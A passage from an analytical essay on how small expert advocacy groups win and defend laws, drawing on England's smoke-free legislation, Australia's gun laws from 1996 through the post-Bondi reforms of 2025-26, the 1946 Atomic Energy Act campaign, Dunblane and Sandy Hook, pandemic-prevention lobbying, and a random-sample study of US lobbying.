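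The government eventually brought in a bill, but it exempted some private clubs and pubs that did not serve food, so ASH had to support the bill while fighting the exemptions. Willmore, writing in *Inside Track* while he was at ASH, predicted that the government would drop the exemptions after a consultation. Instead, members of Parliament rejected them on 14 February 2006 in a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote.

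In a free vote, each member can decide for themselves, so good relations with a minister are not enough. ASH's *10 years of smokefree a victory for parliament and public health* names Labour, Conservative and independent members who were involved. A charity that had tied itself closely to the Labour government would have found it harder to work with the Conservative and independent members, or to oppose the government's exemptions.

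The law took effect on 1 July 2007, which left more than 16 months after the vote to prepare. Some preparation had begun before the vote. According to an account on the environmental health site Sanitarc, ASH and the Chartered Institute of Environmental Health, a professional body, had produced a toolkit for local councils as the 2005 election approached. Councils were a sensible audience because their officers would have to enforce the law and answer pub owners' questions. It is less clear how much ASH contributed to the official publicity in the last months before July 2007.

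ASH's *Smokefree 18 years on* reports that public support rose most during the debate over the legislation, from 2004 onwards, and had reached 82 per cent of adults by 2014. It also counts compliance among the law's successes. Sanitarc says opposition disappeared once the law began. Both accounts come from the law's supporters. The timing of the rise in support suggests that arguing over the law was also a way of explaining it, but the campaign coincided with Ireland's example, and the polls can't separate their effects.

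A review for the Department of Health found that children's exposure to secondhand smoke had fallen and hospital admissions for heart attacks had dropped significantly, according to The Health Foundation's *Smoking ban in England*. A government can cite results like these once the law is in force. The smoking ban was also easier to enforce than Australia's gun ban, because people in a pub can see someone light a cigarette and may object before an inspector arrives. A gun owner can understand the law and still keep a banned rifle hidden in a cupboard.

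### Access or independence

Political scientists distinguish between insider groups, which government consults regularly, and outsider groups, which have to press it without that access. Wyn Grant, who introduced the terms in Britain in the late 1970s, noted that insiders have to accept certain rules, such as keeping discussions confidential. He called some of them "prisoner groups" because they depended on the government for money, staff or offices and could not easily break with it. William Maloney, Grant Jordan and Andrew McLaughlin later separated a group's status, which the government grants, from its strategy, which the group chooses.

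That separation helps explain both cases, in which neither group had to choose one role permanently. The Australian coalition relied on the outsider's strategy of rallies and press coverage, but it had an ally in the prime minister and could get a meeting with state leaders within hours. ASH worked with a professional institute and members of Parliament while opposing exemptions in a government bill.

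Regular access has advantages at this stage. A group that sees draft rules early can point out a mistake before it becomes law, and if ministers and doctors give the same dates and instructions, fewer people will break the law by accident. The Australian campaigners mostly worked without such access.

A group that helps the government explain a law loses some of its freedom to disagree. An official who shares a draft in confidence will expect the group not to denounce it straight away. If the rules turn out to be weak, the minister can truthfully say that the government consulted the experts. In 1996, some people feared that country police would approve any farmer who claimed to need a semi-automatic. If the coalition had helped write the guidance for those officers, it would have shared the blame for each doubtful licence.

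Government funding makes this harder. Suppose $300,000 of a group's $400,000 budget is a ministry grant for public information about the new law. If the group criticises the minister and loses the grant, it has to dismiss most of its staff. If the ministry had instead paid it $40,000 for one leaflet, the group could lose the contract and carry on. The English campaign limited the risk in another way. Two charities paid for the lobbying, so ASH did not need government money for that work.

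Refusing state money also has drawbacks, though the Australian coalition had no choice in the matter. Its volunteers could criticise anyone, but they could not keep up their pace of work for long. By the time Chapman finished his book in 1998, he was no longer active in the coalition, and Peters had taken a research post in the United States. A modest grant might have kept more experienced people at work, but it might also have made them more cautious.

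Working too closely with one government is also risky because governments change. Arnott recounts in *How generational smoking ban came to pass* that the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak introduced a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards, and that it became law under Labour. Campaigners would have struggled to help Labour pass the ban if Labour politicians had seen them as Sunak's allies.

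There is little research on how such coalitions hold together. *Tobacco Control and Health Advocacy in the European Union* (Weishaar, Collin and Amos, 2015) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in a European recommendation on smoke-free places. It starts from the observation that these alliances matter but their workings are "not well understood". The two national cases can't show whether insiders or outsiders do better, because both campaigns won and participants wrote most of the history.

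A group can still reduce the risks by deciding its terms in advance. It can agree with officials on the facts everyone will repeat, such as dates and penalties, and make clear that it has not agreed to defend every clause. It can also publish what money it receives and what it is for.

### When to go back to criticising

A coalition has the clearest reason to resume criticizing the government when the text of a law no longer matches what the government promised. It can find this out only by keeping the original agreement and comparing each bill with it, clause by clause, including the definitions. Crimping, for example, would have let owners keep the guns even though the law still used the word "ban".

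Chapman recommends immediate suspicion of any proposal that the other side supports. This is a useful prompt to look more closely, but a group that treated it as a firm rule would sometimes turn down help. The group has to ask why an opponent likes the change. Shooters liked crimping because it let them keep their semi-automatics. English campaigners, however, wanted pub companies to support a complete ban, and those companies had commercial reasons to agree, since a pub owner could prefer a ban that bound every competitor.

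Missed dates are another warning, especially when the government has announced no new ones. A group should also be wary if it is asked to keep quiet about a known fault until after an election, or if officials stop returning its calls while they are meeting opponents about the details. One late reply may mean only that an office is busy, but the group should not wait to be certain if a vote is near. It should also stay together after the law passes, since by March 1998 Victoria was proposing to relax its gun laws.

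A group can criticize an ally without ending the alliance if it objects to a particular change and keeps supporting the rest of the law. When Ian Armstrong, the New South Wales National leader, went back on his registration pledge in June 1996, Chapman said on television that Armstrong might be captive to a "hillbilly minority". The insult was unwise because the law would work only if rural gun owners obeyed it, but the coalition attacked Armstrong's retreat rather than the whole opposition. Peter Collins, the state's Liberal leader, guaranteed that Howard's laws would pass the state parliament, and they did.

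## Keeping the law after public attention fades

In March 1998, less than two years after Port Arthur, the Victorian government announced amendments to relax its gun laws. Queensland and South Australia were also unhappy with parts of their own laws, and the dispute drew attention to how far every state had already departed from the National Firearms Agreement. Walter Mikac met the Victorian police minister and then warned in *The Age* that other states could follow.

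Howard wanted to discuss guns at a conference with the premiers on 20 March, but they walked out over hospital funding before the meeting reached the subject. Four days later he banned imports of semi-automatic .22 rifles and of semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns, except for farmers with police certification and some clay target shooters. The federal government controls imports, so he did not need the states' consent. A state could still license more people to own these guns, but they would find few to buy. The ban could not affect guns already in the country.

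### Why reforms come undone

Most supporters of a new law go back to their ordinary work once it passes, while opponents still meet at clubs or trade associations and have to live with the rules every day. Parliaments also leave many details to regulations, police guidelines and budgets, which few journalists follow. A law passed in a hurry usually leaves more details open.

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines why some US reforms lasted after passing against well-organised interests. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and closed loopholes, but Congress spent the following years opening new ones. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which let airlines choose their own routes and fares, survived.

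Patashnik attributes the difference to how each law affected the groups around it. Airline deregulation abolished the agency that had protected established airlines from competition. New airlines entered the market and the old ones spent heavily on hub airports. As a result, much of the industry would soon have lost money if regulation had returned. The tax reform left the congressional tax committees with the same powers and facing the same lobbyists, and few businesses had a reason to defend a simpler tax code. In Patashnik's account, a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements its opponents relied on and gives enough people a stake in the new ones.

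His cases are American and mostly economic. A gun law is harder to protect in this way because hardly anyone makes a living from strict gun laws, whereas an airline can build a business on deregulation.

### What the 1996 laws did to the gun lobby

The laws badly hurt gun dealers. Australia's biggest gun distributor announced in April 1998 that it would close, and its owner claimed that national sales had fallen by 80 per cent. Australia imported 20,493 rifles and shotguns in the nine months to March 1998, about a third as many as in the same months a year earlier.

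But the laws also gave shooting clubs a steady income, which Alpers and Ghazarian think may be the reform's "seed of its own destruction". Every owner has to prove a genuine reason for having a gun, and many people in cities can do this only by joining an approved club and shooting there regularly. The Sporting Shooters' Association runs most of the clubs. Its membership grew from 50,000 in 1996 to nearly 200,000 by 2019, and its national branch alone was collecting $10 million a year in fees. The association wants to wind back the agreement, and Alpers and Ghazarian write that it and the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers Party have succeeded to some degree in every state and territory.

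The lobby has not always succeeded. Shooters' groups and arms dealers spent $500,000 on the 2017 Queensland election with no noticeable effect, and the Tasmanian Liberals dropped a promise to relax the rules after a public outcry. Alpers and Ghazarian take this as a sign that most Australians now regard strict gun control as normal. Such public support protects well-known parts of a law, such as the ban on semi-automatics, better than less-known ones, such as the rules on collectors' licences.

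The ministers could have avoided much of this problem in 1996 by capping club fees or letting owners qualify at a range that the association did not run. The campaigners had pressed for owners to prove a genuine reason for having a gun, and there is no sign that they foresaw who would profit from the requirement.

### Weakening without repeal

Many departures from the agreement were in the details. The agreement allowed collectors to own more guns than other people, but only if they were "bona fide". Queensland's act set no test for this and did not require collectors to join a club. New South Wales kept the 28-day waiting period but does not apply it again when an owner buys another gun in the same category, according to MULS's *From Port Arthur to Bondi, Australia’s Gun Laws Need Renewal*, a 2026 essay in a student law publication.

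Enforcement was weak too. All owners had to lock up their guns, but there was little evidence that police checked. In a 1997 Sporting Shooters' Association survey, only 2 per cent of respondents reported a police visit or inspection. This is weak evidence on its own, since the respondents were volunteers and the question was about visits connected with the buyback. But New South Wales did not begin requiring a satisfactory storage inspection before anyone could get a permit to buy a gun until July 2026, according to NSW Police's *Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2025*.

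In 1996 the ministers also agreed to link their police databases so that registration would work nationwide. Nearly 30 years later, Australia's governments were still promising to speed up work on a National Firearms Register. A group that watched only for bills in parliament would have missed this delay.

### The buyback and the number of guns today

One total for the 1996–97 buyback, 640,401 guns, dates from the end of the scheme, and the other, 659,940, comes from research published in 2003. The difference is only 3 per cent and probably reflects claims that the states finished processing after the deadline. The later figure is the better final total.

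Neither figure includes the 68,727 handguns that a second buyback collected in 2003. Alpers and Ghazarian also estimate that Australia destroyed at least a million guns, a third of the national stock, between 1996 and 2015, but that total includes guns that police seized and guns that owners gave up without payment.

Australians have since bought more guns than they gave up. The Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026) counts 4,113,735 guns and 929,741 licences, or 4.4 guns per licence. The department says this is more guns than at the time of Port Arthur, and MULS cites an estimate of 25 per cent more. Several states had no full register in 1996, so the 1996 total behind that estimate is a guess. If the estimate is right, there are still about 17 per cent fewer guns per person than in 1996, because the population has grown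 by about half.

The 1996 laws restricted certain types of gun and the reasons for owning one, but not the total number of guns, so the growth does not by itself breach the agreement. It shows that a law can remain in force while the conditions that worried its supporters return in another form.

### Whether the laws saved lives

A campaign can get its law passed without achieving its purpose. Australia's rate of gun deaths fell by more than half after the 1996 gun laws, but it had already been falling for several years. Researchers have tried different methods of separating the laws' effect from that trend.

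Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and colleagues (2006) compared trends in gun death rates from 1979 to 1996 and from 1997 to 2003. Gun suicides, gun homicides and total gun deaths all fell at least twice as fast after the laws as before. The change for homicides could have been due to chance. The comparison also cannot rule out other causes that arrived at about the same time, such as better suicide prevention.

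Chapman, Alpers and another colleague repeated the analysis in 2016 with data up to 2013. Gun deaths had again fallen faster after the laws, but suicides and homicides by other means had fallen by even more. This is evidence against the idea that people simply switched to other methods, but it also suggests that something besides gun laws was reducing violent deaths. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the laws had caused the fall in gun deaths. Their conclusion is more convincing because Chapman and Alpers had supported the campaign.

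The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill (2010) estimated the buyback's effect by comparing states and territories. Tasmanians handed in one gun for every 11 adults, while people in the Australian Capital Territory handed in one for every 42. If removing guns saves lives, gun deaths should have fallen furthest where owners gave up the most. Leigh and Neill found that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent, with no significant effect on deaths by other means. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar but much less certain.

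Unlike the before-and-after comparison, their method allows for trends that affected the whole country equally. But Australia has only eight states and territories, and the smallest have few gun deaths a year. An 80 per cent fall is also surprisingly large, because Leigh and Neill thought the buyback had removed only about a fifth of the country's guns.

Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi (2010) searched a long series of annual death rates for a sudden break, without specifying the laws' start date in their statistical test. They found no break they could attribute to the laws, and concluded that the laws had no large effects on gun homicide or suicide. Their test is good at finding abrupt changes, but it could have missed a gradual improvement, because the buyback lasted about a year and deaths were already falling.

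Vital City's *A Different Frontier, a Parallel History* describes a review of this literature by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND concluded that the strongest evidence is consistent with the laws having reduced gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, although other causes are hard to rule out.

The ban on semi-automatics was mainly meant to stop massacres. There were 14 mass shootings in the 15 years before the reform, and Alpers and Ghazarian count no public ones in the next 20. If they had continued at random at the old rate of 14/15, or 0.93 a year, the chance of none in 20 years would have been e^(−18.7), or less than one in 100 million. Mass shootings tend to cluster, so the true chance was higher, but luck is still a poor explanation. The calculation can't show that the laws were the cause. The finding is also limited to public shootings. In 2018, a farmer in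 Western Australia shot dead six members of his family.

The case that the laws helped is fairly good for mass shootings and gun suicides but weak for other homicides. Suicides made up 77 per cent of gun deaths in 2016, so the laws may have saved the most lives by preventing suicides, which the 1996 campaign rarely discussed.

### What parliaments passed after the Bondi attack

On 14 December 2025 a father and son opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The father, Sajid Akram, had a recreational licence and six registered guns, and New South Wales had no limit on how many he could own. The 1996 agreement required a reason for each gun but never limited the number, so MULS is only partly right when it argues that the attack exposed the erosion of the 1996 laws.

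Within days, National Cabinet, the regular meeting of the prime minister with state and territory leaders, had promised to:

- limit how many guns one person could own
- restrict open-ended licences and the types of gun that were legal
- make Australian citizenship a condition of a licence
- speed up the National Firearms Register
- use more criminal intelligence in licensing decisions.

The New South Wales parliament passed its law on 24 December, ten days after the attack. The NSW Government's *Tighter gun laws, reforms to bolster community safety pass NSW Parliament* (2025) describes a limit of four guns for most owners and ten for farmers. The law also restricts pump-action and several other types of gun to farmers, cuts magazine sizes, and ends tribunal appeals against licence decisions. Licences now last two years instead of five. Every licence holder must belong to a gun club, which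 could bring more income to the organisations that want to weaken the law.

Renju Rose (2025) reports in *Australian state passes tougher gun, anti-terror laws after Bondi Beach shooting* that the upper house passed Labor's bill by 18 votes to 8. According to Sporting Shooter's *Minns gun laws passed NSW upper house as part of terror Bill* (2025), the Liberals and Greens supported the bill and the National Party voted against it.

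Australia's federal parliament passed the *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Bill 2026* through both houses on a single day, 20 January 2026. The bill set up a national buyback scheme, tightened import controls, allowed background checks to include information from intelligence agencies, and made it a crime to use the internet to deal in instructions for making guns (Parliament of Australia, 2026). It could not limit how many guns a person owned, since that power belongs to the states.

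The federal opposition backed the government in 1996, but it opposed the gun bill that followed the Bondi Hanukkah attack. Israel National News' *Australia passes gun‑control bill after Bondi Hanukkah attack* reports that the lower house vote was 96 to 45. Opposition senators also voted against the bill. If the opposition later won government, it would therefore find it easier to change the law, because doing so would not contradict its earlier vote.

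Several groups were working on gun laws before the Bondi attack. Stephen Bendle of the Australian Gun Safety Alliance had told Vital City a few months earlier that he was worried about rising gun numbers and pressure on states to relax their laws. The Australia Institute, a think tank, had published its finding that the country had more guns than before Port Arthur. Four days after the attack, the Alannah & Madeline Foundation, a charity named after Mikac's daughters, published an analysis of the gaps in the laws. Western Australia had introduced a limit of ten guns before Bondi, so officials in other states had a working example. The groups had evidence and demands ready, but there is little to show that any of them drafted the text that parliaments passed.

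### What stalled

In December 2025, Australia's federal government proposed that the states agree on gun reforms by March 2026 and pass them by 1 July, and it offered to pay half the cost of a buyback (Prime Minister of Australia, *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*). In January, the police ministers and attorneys-general only "discussed options" for a buyback, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Joint Police Ministers Council and SCAG Communique January 2026*.

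By mid-September, Victoria, Queensland, South Australia and the Northern Territory had rejected both the buyback and limits on gun numbers, according to The Point's *Tasmania's new firearm legislation falls short of National Cabinet agreement*. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, which supports limits. In Tasmania, where the 1996 reform began, the lower house passed a bill by 16 votes to 15 after defeating an attempt to add a limit.

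Money partly explains why some states held out in 2026. In 1996 the federal government raised a tax to pay for the guns and eventually covered the cost of the whole scheme. Howard also threatened a referendum. In 2026 the federal government asked each state to pay half. The Australian Capital Territory joined in August, with the federal government paying 75 per cent of the cost, according to Bernama (2026). But several states also objected to the limits themselves, so a better offer might not have persuaded them.

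Even in New South Wales, much remained unsettled. The Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* estimates that the new rules affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24 per cent of the state's registered guns, and 50,000 licence holders. Payments for most guns range from $450 to $1,000. If owners handed in all 274,000 guns at those prices, compensation would cost between $123 million and $274 million.

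The buyback opened on 2 November 2026, more than ten months after the law passed. In 1996, Victoria started buying guns about three months after the agreement. *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales* (UA.News), citing the broadcaster ABC, says that the limits already applied to people buying guns, but existing owners did not yet have to give any up. Officials were still writing the exemptions. The police minister said farmers with several properties and elite athletes might keep more than ten guns with the police commissioner's approval. Interpreting those categories broadly could weaken the limit without another vote in parliament.

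The state's Liberals voted for the law in December 2025, but by September 2026 the opposition was proposing to halt the buyback and review the restrictions, as The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026) reports. The opposition has since promised to abolish the limits for farmers and sport shooters if it wins the state election due in March 2027. Gun owners who expect it to win have a reason to wait before handing anything in, although appointments at the first six police stations filled up.

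### Protecting a law, and what it costs

A coalition has the most influence over a law's safeguards while the government still wants its endorsement. The coalition should therefore ask for safeguards in the original text, although each one has drawbacks.

A fixed review date gives supporters an opening they can plan for years ahead, and the review takes only a few months of officials' time. Opponents can plan for it too, and may have more money by then. The law should stay in force unless parliament votes to change it. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons instead had a ten-year limit, and it expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

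Published records make the quiet weakening of a law easier to spot. A government could safely publish how many exemptions and storage inspections each police district had recorded, but a public list of gun owners would help burglars. Tasmania's police publish figures on gun theft, which The Point used to report that thieves took 164 guns in a year and police recovered only 33. The expense is mostly police time and computer systems. Ministers may also resist publishing numbers that embarrass them.

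Someone has to read those records and report on them. An independent monitor with six staff, at $150,000 each including overheads, would cost $900,000 a year. A $1 annual charge on each Australian gun licence would cover this. The monitor's independence would depend on a secure budget and a legal right to see police data, and a hostile government could still appoint a weak director. Even good information may not change policy. Tasmania's police commissioner consistently called for a limit on gun numbers, and warned her minister in writing in February 2026 about the danger from stolen guns, but the government's bill left the limit out.

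A monitor funded by the state can report a breach but can't campaign against it, so a law also needs a lasting group outside government. An endowment of $10 million earning 4 per cent a year would provide $400,000, enough to employ perhaps three people. The Sporting Shooters' national branch collected 25 times that income in fees. Donors also couldn't then give the $10 million to other causes, and permanent staff may keep making new demands to justify their jobs.

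The Alannah & Madeline Foundation, which also works on issues other than guns, shows what a lasting group can do. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sarah Davies, pointed out that the Tasmanian bill's two main changes, a reclassification of some guns and a citizenship rule, would not apply to existing gun owners. Labor promised to seek a limit again in the upper house.

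## How often the sequence works: other campaigns and larger studies

Australia's gun laws and England's smoke-free law both passed, and failed campaigns seldom leave such full records. To judge how often a small expert group gets its law passed, we also need to look at campaigns that won only part of what they wanted, or nothing, and at studies that chose their cases regardless of outcome.

### The atomic scientists' campaign of 1945 and 1946

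The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had little say in how the United States used it. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago led by the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb on a barren island, hoping that other countries would then agree to control it. The government did not take the advice. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, the War Department asked the scientists to keep quiet, and for two months most did.

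On 3 October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill for governing atomic energy in peacetime. A part-time commission would control all raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. Its full-time administrator and deputy could be military officers, and anyone who broke its secrecy rules would risk years in prison. The bill mentioned peaceful uses only vaguely. May allowed a single day of hearings, at which General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, argued for the bill.

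The scientists disagreed at first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported the bill, and many of his former staff trusted him. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under much tighter rules about what they could tell one another and were more suspicious of the army. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the groups debated the bill by telephone and telegram. By the end of October, the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

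They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the country needed an international agreement because other nations' physicists would soon work out how to build a bomb.

About a thousand scientists took part across the country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Message*. Most of the federation's founders were in their twenties and thirties, and *Newsweek* called them the "reluctant lobby". The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a small Washington office with one secretary. Like the Australian campaigners, the scientists drew on the influence of larger organisations, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions.

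Public pressure got the scientists a second day of hearings on 18 October. The physicists Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson told May's committee that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. The scientists also wrote for newspapers and gave talks. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the House Military Affairs Committee had begun overhauling the bill after receiving a flood of protests from scientists. In March 1946 the scientists published *One World or None*, a book of essays for general readers that sold about 100,000 copies.

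Their most useful ally was Brien McMahon, an ambitious new senator from Connecticut. He persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman, which gave him control of a committee that Corbett had lacked in New South Wales. Edward Condon, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, advised the committee. Its members spent much of November and December learning basic nuclear physics. This expert help was a legislative subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff describe.

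President Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill before the end of November. On 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement under which five civilian commissioners would run the whole programme. The scientists had supplied objections and principles, but two government lawyers, James Newman and Byron Miller, did most of the drafting. Officials also wrote the text in Australia.

### Which aims the scientists won

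Groves's objections to McMahon's bill included weak security, too small a role for the military, and civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In February 1946 newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information, and senators became much more receptive to his view. They added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the War Department and the Navy could follow the commission's work and object to it. Another clause let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces.

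The secrecy provisions changed even more. McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, and the final act had one on its "control". The act classed almost all information about making atomic weapons or using nuclear material as "restricted data", whoever discovered it. It barred the government from sharing this data even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. A spy who passed on restricted data to harm the United States could face death, a penalty the May-Johnson bill had not proposed. The Senate passed the amended bill on 1 June, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

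International control failed altogether. A report that Oppenheimer helped write became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union wanted its own bomb before it would accept controls, and it tested one in 1949.

| What the scientists wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| To stop the May-Johnson bill | Truman dropped it within two months |
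| Civilian control of atomic energy | Civilians ran the new commission, but with a formal channel for military objections. During the 1950s presidents moved most of the weapons into military custody |
| Freedom to exchange research | The act promised it in principle and restricted it heavily in practice |
| International control | The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed |

They therefore won one aim outright, most of another, and little or nothing of the other two. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the McMahon bill as representing the scientists' views "in its initial form", which is a fair qualification. The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that the act relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge, which is too generous, at least about secrecy. Some of the campaigners were soon disappointed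 with civilian control as well. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* reports that the physicist Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, complained to the chairman in 1948 about the commission's reluctance to offend conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

The scientists also had an advantage that few campaigns have, because Congress had to pass some kind of law. The army's wartime control of atomic energy could not continue indefinitely, and Groves wanted a law as much as the scientists did. Delay usually helps a reform's opponents, but in this case it helped the scientists by giving them time to find allies and write a better bill.

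They had done little of the preparation that the Australian case suggests is necessary. They had ideas, professional networks and great prestige, but no organisation or draft bill. Their later setbacks fit the sequence better. The political opening was still there in February 1946, but the spy case had made it useful to their opponents.

### Dunblane and Sandy Hook

On 13 March 1996 a man with four legally owned handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. Britain had no large national gun control group. That summer a few lawyers, academics and bereaved parents founded the Gun Control Network. Friends of the Dunblane families had already started the Snowdrop petition, which collected more than 700,000 signatures, so the campaign for gun control was not purely an expert one.

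Lord Cullen's inquiry gave the new groups seven months to organise. In October he recommended that owners disable their handguns when not shooting, with a ban on keeping them as the fallback. John Major's Conservative government went further the same day and announced a ban on all handguns except .22s, which owners would have to keep at clubs. Parliament passed that law in February 1997. Labour had promised MPs a free vote on a complete ban, and after it won the May election, they voted to ban .22s as well.

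On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Within weeks, President Obama asked Congress for new gun laws. The proposal with the best chance of passing came from two senators, Democrat Joe Manchin and Republican Pat Toomey, who both had high ratings from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby. It would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet. About nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers. On 17 April 2013 the amendment received 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

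American campaigners were better prepared than British ones. The Brady Campaign, a gun control group, had decades of experience, and the country had already used background checks for nearly 20 years, so senators were considering a tested idea. The Senate also acted sooner, voting four months after the shooting, while the first British law took more than 11 months.

The two countries' institutions are part of the explanation. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass what it wants, and in 1997 the main opposition party wanted a stricter ban than the government did. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills. Even if a simple majority had been enough, the amendment would still have had to pass the House of Representatives, where the Republican leaders had shown little interest in it.

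The organised opposition was also far stronger in the United States. Fewer than 60,000 people in Britain legally owned handguns for target shooting. Many more owned shotguns and rifles, which the ban did not affect, so the government could act without confronting every farmer and hunter. The NRA claimed about five million members and warned senators that it would include the vote in their ratings.

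The parties were much further apart, too. Of the 45 Republicans in the Senate, 41 voted against the amendment, as did five Democrats, including the majority leader, who did so for procedural reasons. A Republican who supported the amendment risked losing a primary election, while a Conservative who supported the British ban was following his prime minister.

The proposals also differed in how well they addressed the crimes that prompted them. A ban on handguns would have made the Dunblane killer's guns illegal. The Newtown killer used guns that his mother had bought lawfully after passing the checks, so opponents of the amendment could truthfully argue that it would not have stopped him.

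Two cases can't show which of these differences decided the outcome. But the American campaign had a shocking event, a ready proposal, public support and a willing president and still lost, so those four things are not enough.

Connecticut, New York, Maryland and Colorado tightened their gun laws in 2013, after Sandy Hook, although Colorado voters then removed two state senators who had supported the changes. Congress passed a law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It added checks on buyers under 21 but did not require checks on every sale. Campaigners who started in 2012 had waited more than nine years for a smaller reform than the one they had lost.

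*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, covers gun legislation in every US state over 25 years, whether or not the state had just had a mass shooting. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year by about 15 per cent. Democratic legislatures did not pass significantly more gun laws afterwards, but Republican ones passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions. Focusing events thus reliably produced proposals, but the party in power determined what became law. The study is stronger evidence than any single case because it includes the shootings after which nothing happened.

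### Pandemic prevention after COVID-19

By May 2022 COVID-19 had killed a million Americans, and few events have drawn more attention to a problem. Specialists had spent years preparing proposals for faster vaccine development, better protective equipment and early detection of new viruses. In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend about $65 billion on such measures over seven to ten years.

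Guarding Against Pandemics, a small advocacy group, lobbied Congress to fund pandemic prevention. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional staff member, ran the group with funding from his brother Sam, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Supporters hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into President Biden's main spending bill. Negotiators repeatedly cut the amount as the bill shrank, and the version that became law in August 2022 had no large fund for pandemic prevention. Biden also asked for about $88 billion over five years in his 2023 budget, but Congress did not provide that either.

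In December 2022 Congress did pass the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which reorganised parts of the public health system and created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. An office costs little, and both parties could accept it. The large sums would have had to compete with child care, climate policy and health insurance in a bill that was not mainly about pandemics.

The pandemic had also lasted too long to open a window the way a massacre or an earthquake can. By late 2021 Congress had already spent trillions of dollars on the emergency, the parties disagreed about masks and vaccines, and many voters wanted to hear less about disease. Money for the next pandemic would produce no visible result for years. People could easily believe that the government had already dealt with the problem, which is one of the reasons Kingdon gives for a window closing.

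Wealthy supporters did not make up for this. In 2022 a super PAC (a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates) financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to help Carrick Flynn, a pandemic-prevention specialist, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn lost heavily, and the outside money became an issue in the race. When Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed that November, Guarding Against Pandemics lost its funding and much of its reputation within days. A group with several modest donors would have been less vulnerable to the collapse of one.

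It is hard to say how much the group affected the result. Congress also refused the president large sums, so better lobbying might have changed little. The result also doesn't prove that pandemic lobbying never works, since some of the same people may have helped with the December law.

### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008; published as a book in 2009) used random sampling to avoid covering only famous campaigns to lobby the US federal government. The researchers sampled organisations from legally required lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that lobbied more. They then asked a lobbyist from each to name the last issue that had crossed their desk, however dull. One lobbyist named the question of how much a government programme should pay social workers who treat patients in nursing homes.

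The study covered 98 issues. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They grouped the people involved into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they worked together. About 40 per cent of the advocates were themselves government officials.

They recorded whether policy on each issue had changed significantly, modestly or not at all. Each side then scored 2 if it got what it wanted, 1 if it got part of it, and 0 if it got none of it. A side that wanted to keep the existing policy scored 2 if the policy didn't change.

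After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had still not changed on 58, while 13 had seen modest change and 27 significant change. Most of the changes that did occur were therefore large. On 62 issues, lobbying had started before the study's first two-year period and continued after it, which means at least six years of work.

Resources were only weakly connected with results. The researchers compared each organisation's lobbying budget, campaign donations, membership and other assets with its success. None of the correlations reached 0.10, so each resource on its own accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign donations won 47 per cent. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain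 less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. In Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, Baumgartner said of wealthy interests, "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." When one rich group enters a dispute, another usually joins the opposite side. Rich and poor groups also work together, as when drug companies and AIDS activists jointly lobbied for money to buy medicines for uninsured patients.

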